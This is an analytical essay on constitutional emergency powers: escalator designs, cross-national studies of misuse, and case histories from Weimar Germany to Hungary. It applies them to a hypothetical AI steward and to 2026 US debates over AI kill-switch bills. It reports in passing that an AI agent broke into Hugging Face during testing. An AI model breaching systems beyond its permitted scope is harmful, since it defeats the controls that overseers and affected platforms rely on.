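The escalator counteracts two causes of the ratchet. The power lapses by default, whereas an ordinary statute stays in force. Legislators who fear blame can also vote for the emergency at the start, when it will pass anyway, and cite that vote when they later vote against extending it.

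Ackerman looked for evidence that enough legislators would vote to end an emergency. In the Congress that passed the Patriot Act, 115 members of the House sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on 80 percent of the fifteen issues it scored, more than the 88 needed to block an 80 percent majority in the 435-member House. This is mildly encouraging, but legislators risk more blame for ending an emergency than for most votes on civil liberties.

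Legislators cannot judge an emergency if the government controls what they know about it, and needing large majorities would give the government more reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees and immediate access to every document. The opposition would nominate three candidates for each committee's chair, and the majority would choose the one it found least offensive. After the emergency, a committee with an opposition majority would investigate how the government had used its powers and publish a report within a year.

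South Africa's constitution has a simpler escalator, in which the required majority stops rising at 60 percent. After the 1999 election, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats in parliament. It could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party's votes, but a 70 percent requirement would have left it 14 votes short. Poland instead limits an emergency to ninety days, with one extension of sixty. Ackerman thinks a fixed limit invites officials to break the law in a real crisis, whereas his escalator lets an overwhelming majority extend the emergency.

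His design assumes that attacks are rare and that the legislature contains a real opposition. He accepts that no constitutional design would withstand years of attacks as intense as those of the Palestinian intifada at the time he wrote. An 80 percent rule would not have stopped El Salvador's latest extension, because only one deputy opposed it.

Another law professor, David Cole, grants in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that the escalator might end emergencies on time, but objects that it leaves open the harder question of which powers a government should have in the meantime. Torturing prisoners for six months does more harm than rationing petrol for six years. Ackerman does want to forbid many extreme measures, compensate innocent people whom the police detain, and let judges protect detainees from abuse. But he thinks written limits on a government's powers do little unless another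 institution can stop the government, because a president can always find good lawyers to argue for a looser reading.

Ackerman's system is a poor fit for an AI steward because he designed it for attacks that frighten a country without threatening its existence. He says that giving the executive a free hand "may well be a plausible response" to a threat to a state's survival, and the case for a steward rests on a danger at least that great.

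### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross's *Chaos and Rules* (2003) proposes letting officials sometimes act outside the law. Suppose the police believe there is a bomb somewhere in a district but have no legal power to search every home. A court might stretch the law to permit the search, but the government could then cite the ruling in less urgent cases. Under Gross's model, the law stays the same, and the police search the homes, publicly admit that they broke the law and explain why. The public then decides, through legislators, juries or elections, whether to excuse or punish them.

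In 1861, Abraham Lincoln similarly enlarged the army without Congress's approval. He then told Congress that he had acted, "whether strictly legal or not", expecting it to ratify what he had done. Congress did so that summer.

Gross's model depends on officials confessing and on the public judging them fairly. Ackerman doubts that the public will judge fairly, because it may still be in a panic after an attack. Once officials treat breaking the law as a virtue, they might also stir up more fear so they can keep doing it. It is just as doubtful that officials will confess when they can act in secret. In Gross's model, the prospect of punishment makes officials careful. It might also restrain the people who run an AI steward, but there is no obvious way to imprison or disgrace the steward itself.

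### Voters instead of law

Posner and Vermeule doubt that legal designs can do much to limit emergency power. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that legislatures and courts are too slow and know too little to control a modern president in a crisis. They think politics still constrains him, because he needs public support to win elections and carry out his policies, and people who distrust him will resist giving him more power. He therefore has reason to show good faith, for example by appointing members of the other party or by letting an independent commission examine his decisions.

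Elections can restrain a president only if voters know what he is doing and object to it. Americans voted in two presidential elections without knowing that the National Security Agency was collecting their telephone records in bulk. Elections also do little to protect people whose detention most voters support.

In a 2012 review of Posner and Vermeule's book, the law professor Richard Pildes argued that it separates law from politics too sharply. A president loses more political support for an action that people believe is illegal, he argued, so legal limits can make public opinion a stronger check even when no court enforces them. If he is right, their own theory gives a reason to write clear limits, because voters can more easily see when a president has broken them.

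### An emergency over AI in the United States

In late 2026 Americans were arguing about whether AI itself was a national emergency, and on 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that it was. He said recent disruptions in air travel and banking and security breaches by AI agents could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). He conceded that AI might turn out well without safeguards, but said he would "be rather safe than sorry" (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*).

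Sanders's speech declaring AI a national emergency did not change the law. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, explains that only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, and that no vote followed the speech. Sanders was asking for a statute, which fits Ferejohn and Pasquino's legislative model. His bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but he planned to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats would control both chambers.

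*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Anyone who evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years.

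A commentary from the Cato Institute objects that requiring government approval for new technology would prevent its benefits as well as its harms. Whether that makes a pause unwise depends on how dangerous AI is. The commentary also argues that calling the present situation an emergency could make people less likely to believe a later warning about a real one, such as a widespread cyberattack. This objection has some merit, though waiting for a disaster also has drawbacks, and Sanders cited incidents that he said had already happened. Finally, the commentary argues that the country should decide now how to limit the government's powers if anyone ever declares an AI emergency. This could persuade Sanders's supporters too, since people who think an emergency is likely have the most reason to prepare rules for one.

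The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* reported that Sanders himself co-sponsored proposals under which any emergency a president declares would end after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. Legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver called in November 2026 for short expiry dates, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Under the existing act, a president can renew an emergency every year and veto a resolution to end it. Congress then needs two thirds of both houses to override the veto. If all 100 senators vote, ending an emergency this way takes 67 Senate votes, compared with 21 under Ackerman's escalator.

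All these proposals would restrain a president too eager to use emergency powers. None would force a reluctant president to act, and Donald Trump's administration has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies.

### Frazier's limits on trigger, scope and duration

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (October 2026), Kevin Frazier warned that fear of an AI catastrophe could lead officials to invoke emergency powers routinely before any emergency had occurred. He proposed limits, mainly for state governors, on what can trigger these powers, what they cover and how long they last.

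State emergency law is also broad and partly untested. Thirty-five state constitutions contain Cold War provisions for keeping government running after a disaster. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* notes that courts have not examined which events trigger these provisions or what powers they give legislatures.

Others think the states have already limited their governors too much. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Gregory Schwab (2026) calls the restrictions that many legislatures imposed after the COVID-19 pandemic a "shortsighted and constitutionally suspect overcorrection". A governor stripped of emergency powers may be unable to respond to a fast-moving cyberattack. That is a reason to preserve the power to act in the first days, which even Ackerman's system allows, but not to let a governor keep it for months without a vote.

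Frazier wants an objective trigger, so that officials could not just assert that there is an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, shows how hard such a trigger is to write. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

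A vaguer trigger would avoid this gap but leave more to the judgement of officials, as Schmitt would have expected. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel of experts has recommended letting California officials order the immediate shutdown of systems they deem dangerous when a company refuses to act. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the compliance website Bureau of AI, criticises this proposal and a similar federal one for not specifying what evidence would count. One compromise would let the government act alone under a precise trigger but require the consent of a court or legislature under a broader one.

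Limits on scope look easier. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A power to switch off such systems would be little use against protesters or petty criminals. A presidential declaration could reach further, because it activates powers that Congress wrote into other statutes for other purposes. The president chooses which of those statutes to use, though he must name them.

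Permanent measures fit badly with emergency powers of any scope. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos have proposed a test that would let courts approve emergency measures that fundamentally change the status quo. They say in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that the test is meant for stable democracies with active courts and clear sunset provisions. Critics reply in the same blog that such measures cannot be temporary, since they change the status quo indefinitely. Sanders's ban and his new agency would be changes of this kind. If a president imposed them by emergency decree, either they would lapse with the emergency or the emergency would have to continue. A statute avoids that problem because it can make them openly permanent from the start.

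The pause in Sanders's bill is supposed to be temporary, but it has no fixed end date. It would last until the new agency was running and had written its rules, so a shortage of money or a long dispute over the rules could prolong it. Ackerman's escalator would prevent this, but it might end the pause too easily. The escalator lets a small number of legislators end an emergency, which protects detainees and minorities, who have little influence. An AI company that wanted to resume work would have much more influence, and after about six months it would need to persuade only 21 senators.

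## How often emergency powers are misused: the cross-national studies

Rossiter drew his criteria from the history of five states, and Ackerman designed his escalator with one kind of attack in mind, so neither could say how often governments misuse emergency powers. That requires a long list of emergencies, including routine ones that get little attention. Economists and political scientists have since compiled several such lists. Their studies are the best available evidence on how often misuse occurs, but they mostly measure whether governments broke the law or became less democratic, and a mandate can expand beyond its original task without either happening.

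### Emergencies that broke the constitution

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 declarations of emergency and identified 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful under the country's own constitution. A government could violate its constitution by declaring an emergency unlawfully, ignoring constitutional rules during the emergency, or extending it past the constitutional time limit.

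By this count, about seven in eight emergencies were lawful. But a lawful emergency can last for decades or serve the wrong purpose. El Salvador's emergency and the US emergency over Iran have both lasted through regular renewals, so neither has overrun a legal time limit. An AI steward with an open-ended mandate would have no time limit to overrun, so it would pass this part of the test however long it stayed in power.

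Emergencies that followed political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those that followed natural disasters. This is unsurprising, because a president facing an uprising has opponents he wants to silence, while most parties want the same things after an earthquake. Autocracies also broke their constitutions more often than democracies did.

Bjørnskov and his co-authors then looked more closely at 97 emergencies that governments had declared in response to domestic events. Unlawful emergencies were more common in countries with two legislative chambers, in countries in recession, and in countries whose constitutions listed more grounds for an emergency. In the journal's version of the abstract, they link the finding about two chambers to constitutions that require a second chamber to approve the declaration.

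The higher rate of unlawful emergencies where more people must consent may reflect how the rate is measured, rather than a failure of consent requirements to restrain governments. A president who skips a required upper-house vote acts unlawfully, but a president whose constitution never required the vote can do the same thing lawfully. The rate therefore depends partly on how much each constitution demands. This does not explain the result about grounds, because a constitution that permits emergencies for many reasons should be harder to break. With only 97 cases, either result could be a coincidence.

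### Whether wider powers save lives

People accept emergency powers because they expect them to prevent deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether they do by studying natural disasters, which a government cannot cause in order to gain power. Their data cover up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, limited to years when a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. They split their index of emergency constitutions into two parts. One measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the other measures what powers the executive gains by declaring one, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press.

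*This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) summarizes their finding that the more powers a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in a disaster that affects a given number of people. They had expected governments with more power to save more lives. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the increase in deaths. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easy to declare, especially in severe disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many governments use the extra powers for their own purposes, such as censoring criticism, instead of for rescue work.

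That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The link between wide emergency powers and deaths was about the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If presidents were causing deaths by abusing these powers, the extra deaths should appear mainly where they had invoked them. Wide powers and high death tolls may instead have a common cause. For example, a badly governed country might give its president sweeping powers and also let builders ignore safety rules, and its buildings would collapse in an earthquake whatever the president did. Bjørnskov and Voigt controlled for income, region and form of government, and they checked that disaster-prone countries do not write more permissive constitutions. Those checks make a common cause less likely but cannot rule it out.

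Bjørnskov and Voigt's work on terrorism has a similar weakness. Countries that were under a state of emergency after a terrorist attack went on to suffer more attacks, and their governments became more repressive. Bjørnskov and Voigt take this as a reason to doubt that states of emergency work. But a government that expects more attacks is more likely to declare an emergency, so attacks could be more frequent under emergencies even if the emergencies helped.

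On this evidence, the countries that granted the most power did not get better protection. Someone who wants to give a government or a steward wide powers should therefore at least have to show that the powers will save lives before asking how much liberty to trade for them.

### Democratic decline under an emergency

A government can stay within its constitution and still use an emergency to weaken the courts, the press and the opposition. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studies this in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. It combines records of declared emergencies with ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research institute that asks more than 3,000 experts to assess how democratic countries are. By these ratings, democracy eroded substantially or broke down in 54 cases. After allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality, Lührmann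 and Rooney found that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one.

A year later, the second edition of the same working paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), put the figure at 75 percent. The abstracts of both editions give the same number of democracies and the same years, so the difference must come from how Lührmann and Rooney classified or analysed the same events. Such revisions are normal, and both figures point in the same direction. But 75 percent is an uncertain estimate, because a reasonable change in method moved it by 16 points and both editions could share a larger error.

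Their interpretation also changed. In 2019 they compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make the sickness worse. The second edition dropped the fever from its title and abstract, and presented emergencies as a way for leaders to get around democratic procedures. Someone who reads only the later abstract is more likely to think that emergencies cause decline, although the evidence in both editions is a correlation.

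The percentages also sound more alarming than they are because they compare two risks without giving the size of either. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 20 of every 1,000 democracies without an emergency began to erode in a given year. An increase of 59 percent would make that about 32 under an emergency, and 75 percent would make it 35. In either case, more than 960 would not begin to erode that year. A country under an emergency for ten years would face the higher risk every year, which is one reason time limits matter.

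Democracy eventually collapsed in 86 percent of cases where a state of emergency coincided with a substantial democratic decline, according to Lührmann and Rooney's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). Most democracies that declare an emergency never decline that far, and the figure excludes them.

### Emergencies as a symptom

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments are more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil when the country is also in an economic crisis. An economic crisis can damage a democracy even without an emergency, by making voters angry enough to elect someone who promises to get rid of the established parties. Democracies under emergency rule would then erode more often even if the emergency itself had no effect. Controlling for economic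 development and inequality does not solve this problem, because both usually change too slowly to reflect a sudden crisis, such as a currency collapsing within a week.

An elected leader who already intends to stay in power for good might declare an emergency because it is convenient. If the constitution had made this impossible, he might have packed the courts or changed the election law instead. The emergency would then be part of how democracy ended in his country without being the reason. Turkey's government jailed more than 40,000 people under the emergency it declared in 2016, but the declaration followed an attempted coup, and no one can observe how the government would have responded without emergency powers.

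Some of the democratic decline in the V-Dem ratings could be the emergency itself, including restrictions that the government later lifts. Emergencies often restrict assembly, movement and the press, and V-Dem's experts consider such freedoms when they judge how democratic a country is. Lührmann and Rooney count only substantial declines, which should exclude most short and mild emergencies but not a long and severe one.

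Comparing emergencies with different triggers can help separate these explanations. An earthquake is as likely to strike under a sincere democrat as under an aspiring dictator, so emergencies after natural disasters should depend less on who is in power. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compares emergencies in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. He finds that democracy declined where governments declared emergencies over domestic events that people had caused, but finds no such link for natural disasters.

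This is some evidence for the fever theory. If emergency powers were dangerous in anyone's hands, they should do some damage after floods too. But governments probably use different powers after a flood, such as evacuating towns and requisitioning boats, and have little reason to arrest their critics. The damage might come from the powers that governments use against people, in which case the triggers would differ and the emergencies would still be a cause. Peltz also finds that abuse is less likely where the high court is independent, where opposition parties can investigate the government, and where the constitution's emergency provisions have certain features. If institutions can reduce the harm, then at least some of it is not simply the result of a crisis that would have done the same damage anyway. (Countries with strong courts and oppositions may also elect fewer leaders who want to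 abuse an emergency.)

The findings on man-made emergencies are more relevant to judging a steward than those on natural disasters, because a steward would watch for people who might build weapons and would need powers over people.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 came close to being a natural experiment, because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months. Italy declared an emergency on 31 January 2020. By 10 May, 99 governments had done so, almost exactly half of the world's total, and the number later reached at least 125. Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *State of Emergency* that only half of the governments with emergency provisions in their constitutions used them during the pandemic, though some of the others used different powers.

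Bjørnskov and Voigt examined what made a government more likely to declare an emergency on any given day during the first wave. Governments that would gain more power from a declaration were more likely to make one, in democracies and autocracies alike. Countries with a strong rule of law and a free press were less likely to declare an emergency. The number of hospital beds made no clear difference, although many governments said they were acting to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed.

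Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments behaved like "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their own results contradict the second claim, since governments were more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose. The first claim may be true but does not follow, because a health minister who cared only about saving lives would also be more willing to declare an emergency if doing so gave her useful new powers.

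Many governments did not need to declare an emergency because they could already rule by decree. Among democracies whose constitutions offered relatively few emergency powers, 79 percent of those with weak decree powers had declared an emergency, compared with 41 percent of those with strong ones. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's president had already issued numerous orders in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. All the studies that start from a list of declared emergencies risk missing governments like these, a gap that Agamben would expect.

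The evidence on how governments used their pandemic powers is mixed. Bjørnskov and Voigt counted 132 actions against journalists, such as arrests, bans on reporting and new restrictive laws. They say many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. That may be true, but governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take these actions than governments that had not. The constitution did seem to matter in autocracies, where 52 percent of those with many emergency powers in their constitutions arrested journalists, compared with 16 percent of those with few. There was no clear difference among democracies.

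The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg were more optimistic. They argued that courts, legislatures and regional governments had restrained national leaders in many countries, so fears of overreach might be exaggerated. Bjørnskov and Voigt replied that if top courts had to hear dozens of cases about governments exceeding their powers, this also showed how often governments tried to. Both arguments can be right, since the cases show that leaders tested their limits and that others challenged them, but only the outcomes could show who usually won.

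Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies, whereas autocracies had been the worse offenders in the earlier data. The risk of unlawful behaviour was also higher in countries with a better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. Breaches may come to light more often where courts are independent and reporters can ask questions, but this was also true before the pandemic, so it cannot fully explain the reversal. Perhaps democratic governments that normally obeyed their constitutions found that the rules did not suit a pandemic. Serbia's government, for instance, banned gatherings of more than 100 people four days before declaring its emergency. It then argued that parliament could not meet, so parliament did not confirm the declaration as the constitution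 required.

If the finding is right, it is not safe to assume that a well-run democracy will keep to its limits in an unfamiliar crisis. This matters for a steward because its defenders have such a crisis in mind.

The number of declarations does not show whether or when emergencies ended. Bjørnskov and Voigt's data on the first wave stop on 10 May 2020, too early to observe this. Italy's emergency, the first to start, ended after 26 months, and Singapore deleted its tracing data, but two cases are not enough to calculate a rate. Even a full list of end dates would not show which measures stayed in law. A number of countries passed laws during the pandemic that made it a crime to spread false news, without clearly defining what counted as false. Such a law can outlive the emergency unless its text says otherwise. Bjørnskov and Voigt therefore recommend that every law passed under an emergency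 should expire with it, and that a government wanting to keep one would have to take it through parliament again in the ordinary way.

### Rates of persistence, expansion and decline

These studies only partly show how often emergencies last too long. The 115 unlawful emergencies include some that broke other rules, so at most about 13 percent of the 853 emergencies ran past a constitutional time limit. The share that outlasted the danger could be much higher, because a legislature can lawfully renew an emergency that is no longer necessary. To measure that share, researchers would have to decide when each danger ended, which governments and their critics often dispute.

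*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) avoids that judgement by measuring how quickly countries regained their earlier civil liberties and institutional quality after about 850 emergencies. This more directly addresses the worry that emergency measures persist. But a country's overall score could recover while a single surveillance law stayed in force, and the ratchet effect could consist of many such laws.

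No comparable rate exists for how often emergency powers expand beyond their original purpose. Bjørnskov and his co-authors count breaches of the constitution during an emergency, so they would not count a government that lawfully uses an anti-terrorism power against climate protesters. To measure expansion, a researcher would need to know the original purpose of each power and then find out whom officials used it on, which governments often keep secret. Claims that mission creep is nearly certain, or that it is rare, therefore rely on selected cases.

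The evidence on democratic decline is stronger. Democracies under a state of emergency declined 59 to 75 percent more often than those without one, depending on the estimate. The emergencies themselves probably account for only part of this increase, because economic crises and ambitious leaders make both emergencies and decline more likely. Still, the increase suggests that a constitutional democracy takes some risk when it uses emergency powers.

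More precise data on timing would help show whether emergencies cause democratic decline or are a symptom of it. If a democracy's ratings were already falling in the months before a declaration, the emergency was at least partly a symptom. If they fell only afterwards, the case that the emergency caused the decline would be stronger, though a sudden crisis could still explain both the declaration and the decline. Researchers could also compare emergencies that a legislature narrowly approved with ones it narrowly rejected, since countries on either side of a close vote should be fairly similar. Such votes may be too rare to give a firm answer, because legislatures seldom refuse an emergency when people are frightened.

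Measuring how often emergency powers persist or expand would require a record of each individual power, as would testing Agamben's thesis. The pandemic would be a good place to start because many governments took similar powers at the same time and for the same stated reason.

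## Emergency regimes that lasted or entered ordinary law

Nobody has traced individual powers through hundreds of emergencies, but this can be done for a few well-known ones. Weimar Germany, Egypt, Israel, France and Hungary are often cited because their emergencies lasted a long time or left permanent laws behind. Like Agamben's cases, they therefore cannot show how often emergencies do either. The Israel Democracy Institute, which studied Hungary and four other countries where democracy declined, notes that many democracies have gone through emergencies without breaking down. The well-known cases are more useful for showing how a power outlasts the danger that justified it.

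### Weimar Germany

In the early years of the republic, President Friedrich Ebert used Article 48 mainly against revolts, and those emergencies ended. After Hitler's failed putsch in November 1923, Ebert gave executive power to the head of the army, General Hans von Seeckt, who returned it a few months later.

In July 1930, the Reichstag rejected the budget of Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who had no majority. President Paul von Hindenburg put the budget into force by emergency decree. The Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, as the constitution allowed, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version of the decree. In the election that September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, still the largest party, then stopped trying to revoke Brüning's decrees because they feared that another election would help Hitler. In 1932, the Reichstag passed five laws,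 while the president issued about sixty emergency decrees.

This was expansion, and it also made the emergency harder to end. Anyone can see when a revolt is over, but a depression has no clear last day, and a parliament without a majority may stay that way for years. The targets changed too. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia, the largest German state, which the Social Democrats led. (Schmitt, who read the article broadly, defended this in court.)

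On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire destroyed the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed the decree that suspended basic liberties. Its stated purpose was to defend the state against communist violence. The police arrested thousands of communists within weeks, but courts later upheld the decree's use against church groups too, reasoning that anything that divided Germans helped communism. By then nobody could revoke the decree. The Reichstag had tried to veto an emergency decree in 1930 and failed, and in March 1933 it gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament.

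### Egypt

On 6 October 1981, Islamist soldiers assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, at a military parade. The government declared a state of emergency under a 1958 law that let it detain people without charge, ban gatherings, censor the press and send civilians to special courts with no right of appeal. Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, asked parliament to renew the emergency for up to three years at a time, and parliament, which his party controlled, always agreed.

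By the end of the 1990s Egypt's security forces had largely defeated the armed groups that had fought the government, although bombings continued in Sinai in the following decade. The emergency powers were also used in cases unrelated to terrorism. In 2001 prosecutors brought 52 men whom the police accused of homosexual conduct before an emergency court. Mubarak promised in his 2005 election campaign to replace the emergency with an anti-terrorism law, but parliament renewed the emergency in 2006, days after bombs killed people in the resort of Dahab, and then twice more.

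The renewals stopped only after an uprising forced Mubarak from office in February 2011. The protesters had demanded an end to the emergency, and the generals who took over from him let it expire on 31 May 2012. In 2017 President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared another after bombings at two churches. He lifted it in October 2021, but parliament soon amended the counter-terrorism law to let him impose curfews and similar measures without declaring an emergency. That amendment was the normalization stage, the last of the three failures to occur in Egypt.

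### Israel

Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, when its Provisional State Council declared one during the war that followed independence. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, usually renews it for a year at a time. In November 2026, eight of its 120 members voted to extend it and one voted against, according to JNS's *Knesset votes to extend longstanding state of emergency*. This extension lasts only until 18 March 2027, because the temporary committee that handled it after the October election could approve no more than four months.

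Israel's state of emergency allows the government to issue regulations that override ordinary laws. These regulations expire after three months unless the Knesset extends them, as Johnson explains in *Permanent Emergency*, a comparison of France and Israel. Such extensions, like the emergency itself, can attract little interest. In July 2026 the Knesset extended wartime rules on holding terrorism suspects until the end of January 2027, passing the two bills 9–0 and 6–0 despite a ceasefire, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Чрезвычайные нормы содержания террористов под стражей продлены до января 2027 года* (2026).

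Supporters of Israel's state of emergency have a strong argument that the danger never ended, since the country has fought wars in almost every decade of its existence. If they are right, the emergency has not outlasted the danger. There is clearer evidence that its use has expanded, because governments have used emergency mechanisms for matters unrelated to security, as Johnson notes. For example, a 1957 law lets ministers regulate goods and services while an emergency is in force.

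Laws like this also give the Knesset a reason to renew the emergency that has little to do with the level of danger. If the emergency lapsed, the 1957 law and a 1979 law on detention without trial would stop applying. Legislators could rewrite these laws so they didn't depend on an emergency, but that would take time and might start an argument about each one, whereas renewal takes one vote.

Israel has held competitive elections throughout its state of emergency, and its Supreme Court has limited how governments use emergency regulations. A permanent emergency therefore need not end in dictatorship, although Agamben thought constitutional dictatorship must. The court's rulings have affected individual measures but have not ended the emergency.

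### France

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law, at first for twelve days. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. The police could now search homes and place people under house arrest without a judge's prior approval.

On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for another six months. The attack made the emergency powers much harder to give up, although their failure to prevent it could have been a reason to doubt their value.

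The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that made several emergency powers available in normal times. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security perimeters. Parliament had set the main measures to expire at the end of 2020, but it postponed the expiry and made the measures permanent in 2021.

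France's new law brought emergency powers into ordinary law but narrowed some of them, so Johnson's conclusion that the emergency ended only in form is too strong. Officials could confine a suspect to a town but not to his home, and they needed a judge's approval to search a house. They could use these powers only to prevent terrorism, so they could no longer confine people over expected violence at a climate summit, as they had in 2015.

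The new law removed a useful check. During the emergency, the government had to explain to parliament every few months why the powers were still necessary. Once the powers were permanent, opponents needed a majority to repeal them. Judges only partly replaced this check. France's highest administrative court held that emergency measures required the strictest level of review, but an analysis cited by Johnson found that courts often applied a lower standard to nearly half of the measures.

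### Hungary

Viktor Orbán's government declared a *state of danger* on 11 March 2020 because of the coronavirus, which under Hungarian law let it suspend or override laws by decree. In May 2022, as the pandemic emergency was about to end, the government declared a new state of danger because of the war in Ukraine. The powers stayed much the same, and apart from a brief interruption Hungary was under a state of danger for six years.

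Hungary's parliament needed a two-thirds majority to extend the state of danger, and could do so by up to 180 days at a time. In October 2025 it voted 127 to 56 for an extension, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025). The government said it needed the powers to help people fleeing Ukraine. Yet it had not classified Transcarpathia, the Ukrainian region that borders Hungary, as affected by the war, so families from there could not get state housing and some became homeless.

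Many of the decrees had little to do with the war. One gave the justice minister access to police and secret service files on a human trafficking case. Another, from 3 February 2026, ended lawsuits by Budapest and other municipalities over a mandatory contribution to the state and barred them from filing new ones. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) argues that parliament's consent was a largely illusory safeguard because the government had a stable two-thirds majority. The committee's co-chair told Telex that emergency decrees had helped Orbán's party, Fidesz, before the 2022 election. One lifted the confidentiality of tax records so that the prime minister could write to parents who had received refunds.

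Orbán lost the next election despite his emergency powers. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats on 12 April 2026 (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). Magyar then asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger, due to expire on 13 May, until the end of the month. At least 160 emergency decrees would lapse with it, and he said he needed a few weeks to amend the law and avoid chaos. The outgoing Fidesz government, which had renewed the state of danger for years, let it expire, Telex reported in *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026).

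At its first sitting, on 9 May, Hungary's new parliament turned emergency decrees into ordinary law. It bypassed its standard procedure and voted 190 to 6 in favour, according to XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026). Many of the measures it kept were economic, including price caps on fuel and a pause in loan repayments for farmers. XpatLoop's *War-Related State of Emergency Lifted in Hungary* (2026) reported that the law also lets the police temporarily close premises linked to organised crime. Former opponents of the emergency thus normalized some of its measures, which was partly sensible because farmers had made plans that relied on the decrees. But a single rushed vote on so many measures gave deputies little chance to ask which ones the country still needed.

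Hungary introduced a separate "state of crisis due to mass migration" in September 2015, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Overview of the main changes since the previous report update* (2026). It suspends parts of the asylum law and applies special rules to people who enter the country irregularly. Magyar's government extended it in September 2026 until 31 December, although the conditions that could justify it were absent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026).

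Magyar is unlikely to have wanted to protect Orbán's system, since in July his majority had restored the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction, which Orbán had cut back. He explained the extension by saying that "even the smallest legal change could breach the protection of Europe's external borders", as quoted in XpatLoop's *Migration State of Emergency in Hungary Extended until Year End* (2026). He pointed to a recent border crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa. His reasoning fits the unequal risk of blame that ratchet theorists describe.

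### Why governments could keep renewing

The table compares the five cases. It can suggest explanations but not test them, because some emergencies that ended on time may have had the same features.

| Case | Could people see when the danger was over? | Who could refuse to continue? | What did continuing cost politically? | What else did the powers do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930–33 | After a revolt, but not in a depression | The Reichstag, but the president could dissolve it | Little, once the Social Democrats feared an election | Passed budgets, removed Prussia's government |
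| Egypt, 1981–2012 | No | A parliament the ruling party controlled | Little until the 2011 uprising | Controlled the opposition, punished private conduct |
| Israel since 1948 | No | The Knesset | Almost nothing | Regulated goods and services |
| France, 2015–17 | No | Parliament | Less than ending it seemed to | Confined people during a climate summit |
| Hungary's state of danger, 2020–26 | For the pandemic, but a war replaced it | One third of the deputies voting | Little while Fidesz was united | Capped prices, ended lawsuits, helped a campaign |

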